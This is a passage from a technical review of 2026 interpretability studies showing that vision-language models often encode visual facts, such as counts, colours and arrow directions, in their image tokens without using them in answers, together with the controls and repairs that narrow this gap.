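Their criterion for a successful probe is also lenient. Each layer's score comes from whichever patch did best on the test images. With 200 images and two possible answers, guessing on one patch scores at least 57% about 3% of the time, and every layer has many patches. Scores slightly above 50% are therefore weak evidence that a patch contains the direction.

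Another possible explanation for the model's low score is that the question didn't define the two possible answers, "forward" and "backward". On flowcharts, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 50.0% on direction, which is what a model would get by giving the same answer every time. Such a model might have the direction available but fail to match it to the correct word.

Yoshida and colleagues tested whether the model uses this information by applying mean replacement to the positions where a probe had beaten chance. They compared the drop in accuracy with that from replacing the same number of random positions. Replacement at the language model's input lowered accuracy by 52.0 points more than the random comparison for node shape, and by 28.8 points more for edge colour. The difference for edge direction was 0.5 points, but accuracy on that question had almost no room to fall. For shape, the selected positions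 cluster around node A, so replacing them removes most of the node. The model evidently needs those tokens, but it may not use the particular signal that the probe found.

### Errors in counting

Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, divided counting errors into two parts. A linear probe examines each patch of a Go board and decides whether it contains a black stone. The sum of these decisions is the hidden number $N_H$. With $N_G$ for the true count and $N_P$ for the model's answer, they define

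$$\text{vision gap}=|N_H-N_G|,\qquad \text{language gap}=|N_H-N_P|.$$

If a board has 12 black stones and the probe predicts 12 but the model outputs 9, the vision gap is zero and the language gap is three.

A small vision-language model was trained from scratch to count up to 99 characters in text but only up to 49 stones in images. It was always right on boards with up to 49 stones and always wrong on boards with more, although it had learned the number words up to 99. The probe, also trained only on boards with up to 49 stones, still gave the correct total for boards with 120. Qwen3-VL-32B showed a similar pattern on smaller boards. Its vision gap averaged less than 0.1 stones, but its answers got worse beyond about five stones and were nearly always wrong once there were 15.

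Pang and colleagues' probe detects stones, and a formula outside the model adds them up. The tokens contain the position of every stone, which is enough to work out that there are 75. But a model could read all 75 positions correctly and still be unable to add them. That failure would look the same as the language gap that Pang and colleagues conclude exists, in which the model perceives the quantity and fails only to map it to a number word.

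Two other tests better support their conclusion. In the first, the small model also learned to judge whether a board and a list of characters had the same number of items, again with at most 49 stones in training. It was more than 70% accurate on boards with 50 to 99 stones, none of which it could count, so some information about larger quantities did affect its answers. In the second, the researchers masked one to five of the tokens that the probe had identified as stones, and the model's count fell by exactly that number. This is readout of structured information in the full sense, since each stone changes the answer by one. However, the test covered only boards with up to 49 stones, which the model already counted correctly.

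### Bounding the sources of error

If a model says that a red traffic light is green, either the image tokens lack the evidence that the light is red, or the model didn't use that evidence. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimated how often each happens. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs.

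Their probe passes the vectors at the object's image positions through the model's output layer, which ranks every word in the vocabulary. If "red" ranks above most other colour words, that counts as evidence for red. A logistic regression combines the evidence from all layers into a single decision, and a second probe checks for evidence of the object itself. Together, the two probes found evidence for the correct answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

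Since the probe can be wrong, Veikherman and colleagues also derive bounds. Let $\mu$ be the true share of errors in which the tokens contain the evidence, and let $a$ be the share in which the probe finds none. The errors that really lack evidence make up $1-\mu$ of the total. If the probe correctly finds nothing in a fraction $r$ of these, they alone contribute $(1-\mu)r$ to $a$, so

$$(1-\mu)\,r\le a,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \mu\ge 1-\frac{a}{r}.$$

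$r$ is unobservable, so they estimate it by adding noise to the object and measuring $a_-$, the share of errors in which the probe then finds nothing. A moderately noisy image still contains some evidence, so $a_-$ should be no larger than $r$, and substituting $a_-$ for $r$ gives a conservative lower bound. For LLaVA, $a$ is 0.156 and the bound is 77.5%, which implies that $a_-$ is about 0.69. For Qwen, the bound is 61.0%.

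The upper bound works in the same way:

$$\mu\le \frac{b}{b_+},$$

where $b$ is the share of errors in which the probe finds evidence, and $b_+$ is that share after they blur everything except the object. The blurring hardly helped the probe, so the upper bound rules out very little.

The lower bound assumes that $a_-$ does not exceed $r$, which may be false. The word "yellow" might rank highly at a banana's tokens just because bananas are usually yellow, so the probe would report evidence even if the tokens contained nothing about this banana's colour. Noise that hides the banana would also prevent this guess, which could push $a_-$ above $r$ and make the bound too high. The bound also depends on the amount of noise. The researchers chose 30% using a separate validation set. The bound would be zero with no noise and about 85% with 90% noise, based on their figures for LLaVA.

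The probe's task is also easier than the model's, because an annotated box gives the probe the object's location, while the model has to locate the object using the question.

### A three-legged ostrich

Some wrong answers match what is usually true instead of what the picture shows. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, studied pictures edited to change a familiar count, such as an ostrich with three legs. At each layer, they trained a probe that used the vector at the answer position to predict a count from one to nine.

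They then took the cases in which Qwen2.5-VL had answered with the familiar count. The probe gave the true count a probability above 50% at one or more intermediate layers in 49.8% of these cases for the 3-billion-parameter model and 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model. They considered only layers where the probe was more than 90% accurate on held-out data, but several layers could qualify in each case, which gave the probe several chances to succeed. The probe might also have learned a pattern in the dataset, such as that birds in edited pictures tend to have three legs.

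A test with 197 matched pairs addresses the second problem. Each pair has a normal picture and an edited version of it, with the same question. A guess based on the kind of animal would be the same for both pictures, so comparing them cancels it out. The smaller Qwen model was right about 138 of the normal pictures and only 6 of the edited ones. The edit is in effect a source swap, and in 131 of those 138 cases it did not change the model's answer.

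For each pair, Zhou and colleagues measured how far the edit moved the probe's prediction towards the true count, and how far it moved the model's scores in the same direction. A one-standard-deviation shift in the probe's prediction went with a change in the model's scores of 0.123 in the middle layers (12 to 23) and 0.876 in layers 24 to 35. Changes that the probe detects in the middle layers are therefore a poor guide to whether the model will revise its answer.

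They also ran interchange interventions. They ran the model on the normal picture, replaced the vector at the answer position in one layer with the one from the edited picture's run, and measured how much the true count gained relative to the familiar one. Making the replacement after the last layer transfers the whole effect of the edit, which averaged 0.301. The replacement transferred 0.067 at the input to layer 27 and 0.223 at that layer's output. The entire increase came from the layer's attention step.

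This shows where the answer position acquires most of the information that changes the answer. It doesn't show that the model ignores everything earlier, because the layers after an early replacement still attend to the normal picture's image tokens and can restore the familiar count. The small total also shows that the model responds to the third leg, but usually too weakly to change its answer.

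### Where the gap disappears

*Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026) found that whether a vision-language model has the right answer hidden near its output depends on the task. Each question shows a marked point or shape in one image and four lettered options in another, and the model has to choose the match. Zhang's probe uses only the vector at the answer position, which the model itself uses to answer.

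With invented shapes, where the right option is an exact copy of the marked shape, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 41% of questions correctly and the probe 64%. With photographs, the difference nearly vanished. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with chance at 25. "Same scene" means matching a point in two views of one scene. "Same part" means matching, for example, the left ear of two different cats. The calibrated answers are corrected for the model's bias towards particular letters.

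| Model | Task | Answers | Calibrated answers | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Same scene | 77.0 | 77.8 | 80.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Same part | 43.8 | 46.0 | 43.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Same scene | 54.3 | 53.6 | 54.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Same part | 35.5 | 36.9 | 31.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Same scene | 59.0 | 59.1 | 60.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Same part | 40.7 | 40.4 | 35.1 |

On the "same part" task, the information was still in the image tokens. A readout that compared the tokens at the marked locations beat the probe at the answer position by 14 to 26 points. The language model had either failed to make the comparison or made it too weakly for the result to reach the answer position. This readout is given the marked locations, so it shows what the tokens contain, not what the model could easily find. It is uninformative for the invented shapes, because identical pixels produce nearly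 perfect matches before the language model processes the tokens.

Zhang also tested whether the model uses the signal that the probe found at the answer position. Removing the probe's directions from the vector, or amplifying the vector along them by a factor of two or four, changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Removal alone would be weak evidence, because the model might get the same information by another route. But if the model were using the signal too weakly, amplifying it should have raised accuracy. The result was the same for points in the same scene, where Qwen was right 77% of the time. So even when the model answers correctly, a probe at the answer position may find a signal that the model does not use to answer.

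### A fairer comparison

A probe usually has several advantages over the model. It learns from labelled examples, chooses among a fixed set of answers, and often uses whichever layer works best. The model has to interpret an unfamiliar question and express the answer in the expected form.

*Responses Fall Short of Understanding* (Kawasaki, Tanaka and Nishida, 2026) compared probes with models' own answers on yes-or-no questions about document images, such as whether a highlighted region is a title. The best probe beat the model's answers for all three models and all four tasks. But the probes learned from at least 74,000 labelled examples per task, and the study kept only items that a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, got wrong. One of the three tested models was a larger version of this small model. If the small model was given the same yes-or-no questions, the correct answer was always the opposite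 of its own. A probe could then succeed by learning which cues misled the small model and giving the opposite answer, while a larger version that tends to make the same mistakes would do badly.

In the same experiment, probes on the average of the image tokens stayed close to 50%. Kawasaki and colleagues suggest that this is because averaging dilutes local details and because the image comes before the question. The second reason could explain the result by itself. The answer for a highlighted title is "yes" if the question is about titles and "no" if it is about tables, and the image tokens can't reflect which question will follow. A probe that sees only these tokens can't predict the answer, even if the tokens identify the region perfectly. It should predict the type of region instead.

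Three controls make the comparison fairer.

Calibration tests whether the model's scores already contain the answer. Suppose the evidence puts B's score 1 above the other letters, but the model adds 2 to A's score whatever the evidence. It will answer A. Calibration trains a small classifier on the four scores, which can learn to subtract the 2 and recover B. In Zhang's experiment with nameable shapes, calibration closed the gap with the probe for Qwen3-VL-2B, so there was no sign of a separate hidden answer. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the probe still led by 19 points, and by 21 on shapes without names.

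A question-only probe receives the question without the image, so it can succeed only by using regularities in the questions and answers. Veikherman and colleagues' result needs such a control to show how often one can guess an object's colour from its name. Zhang ran a similar check by replacing both images with plain grey, and the probe's accuracy fell to 31.5% or less. The model's answers need this control too. When Zhou and colleagues blurred pictures until outlines were unrecognisable, about half of the answers on RePOPE, a benchmark about which objects are present, never changed, and those answers were still more than 90% accurate.

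Light tuning gives the model some of the training that the probe had. In one test, Qwen3.5-27B was asked for the exact number of blocks of each colour in objects built from coloured blocks. It was right for 3.0% of the objects, while a probe on its image tokens, trained on 800 other objects, was right for 65.0%. Lightly tuning the language model on the same 800 objects, with the vision encoder frozen, raised its score to 68.6% and closed the 62-point gap. All three scores come from the same encoder's output, but the tuned score measures what the model can quickly learn to read out rather than what it already reads out.

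### What repairs show about the failure

If tuning changes only the language model and accuracy rises on new images, the information must already have been in the image tokens. Yoshida and colleagues tuned Qwen3-VL-8B this way on 4,900 diagrams, and accuracy on edge direction rose from 53.9% to 70.8%. Some of the gain may come from learning what "forward" meant, but the model could not have used that word correctly without information about the arrow. Accuracy on two-step paths rose to only 59.1%, but reached 68.0% when they also tuned the vision encoder, so part of the problem with paths seems to lie in the image tokens.

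Zhang's repair is more precise. In each model, 16 or 32 attention heads perform most of the comparison between the two images. Zhang trained only the query and key weights of these heads, about 0.02% of the model's parameters, and accuracy on the "same part" task rose by 25 to 28 points. Performance on other benchmarks also improved. Queries and keys determine where a head attends but not what it copies, so the original models' main difficulty was probably finding the matching tokens.

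Without changing any weights, Veikherman and colleagues increased the attention from each text token to the object's image tokens. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where their probe had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference supports dividing the errors into these two groups, although objects that are easy for the probe may also be easier for the model. Most of the errors with evidence remained, so increasing attention to the right tokens is often not enough.

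The repairs also work at different depths. Kawasaki and colleagues narrowed the gap on documents more by tuning selected intermediate layers than by tuning all of them. Zhou and colleagues tuned the smaller Qwen model on edited pictures, which raised its accuracy from 11.6% to 65.2% on the cases they analysed. Moving only the tuned middle layers into the original model raised accuracy to 24.3%, while moving the last 14 to 20 layers gave the largest improvement. The best place for a repair therefore depends on the task, and a result about counting legs may not apply to reading arrows.

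A repair can also be narrower than its score suggests, because tuning can teach a model to answer one question from the tokens without making the same information available for a closely related one. After training on coloured blocks, Qwen3.5-27B could often give the number of blocks of every colour, which determines which colours are most common. Yet when asked for the most common colours, it was right for only 35.0% of the objects when working from the pictures, compared with 74.2% when given its own counts as text. Even for objects it had counted perfectly, it was right only 40.8% of the time from the picture.
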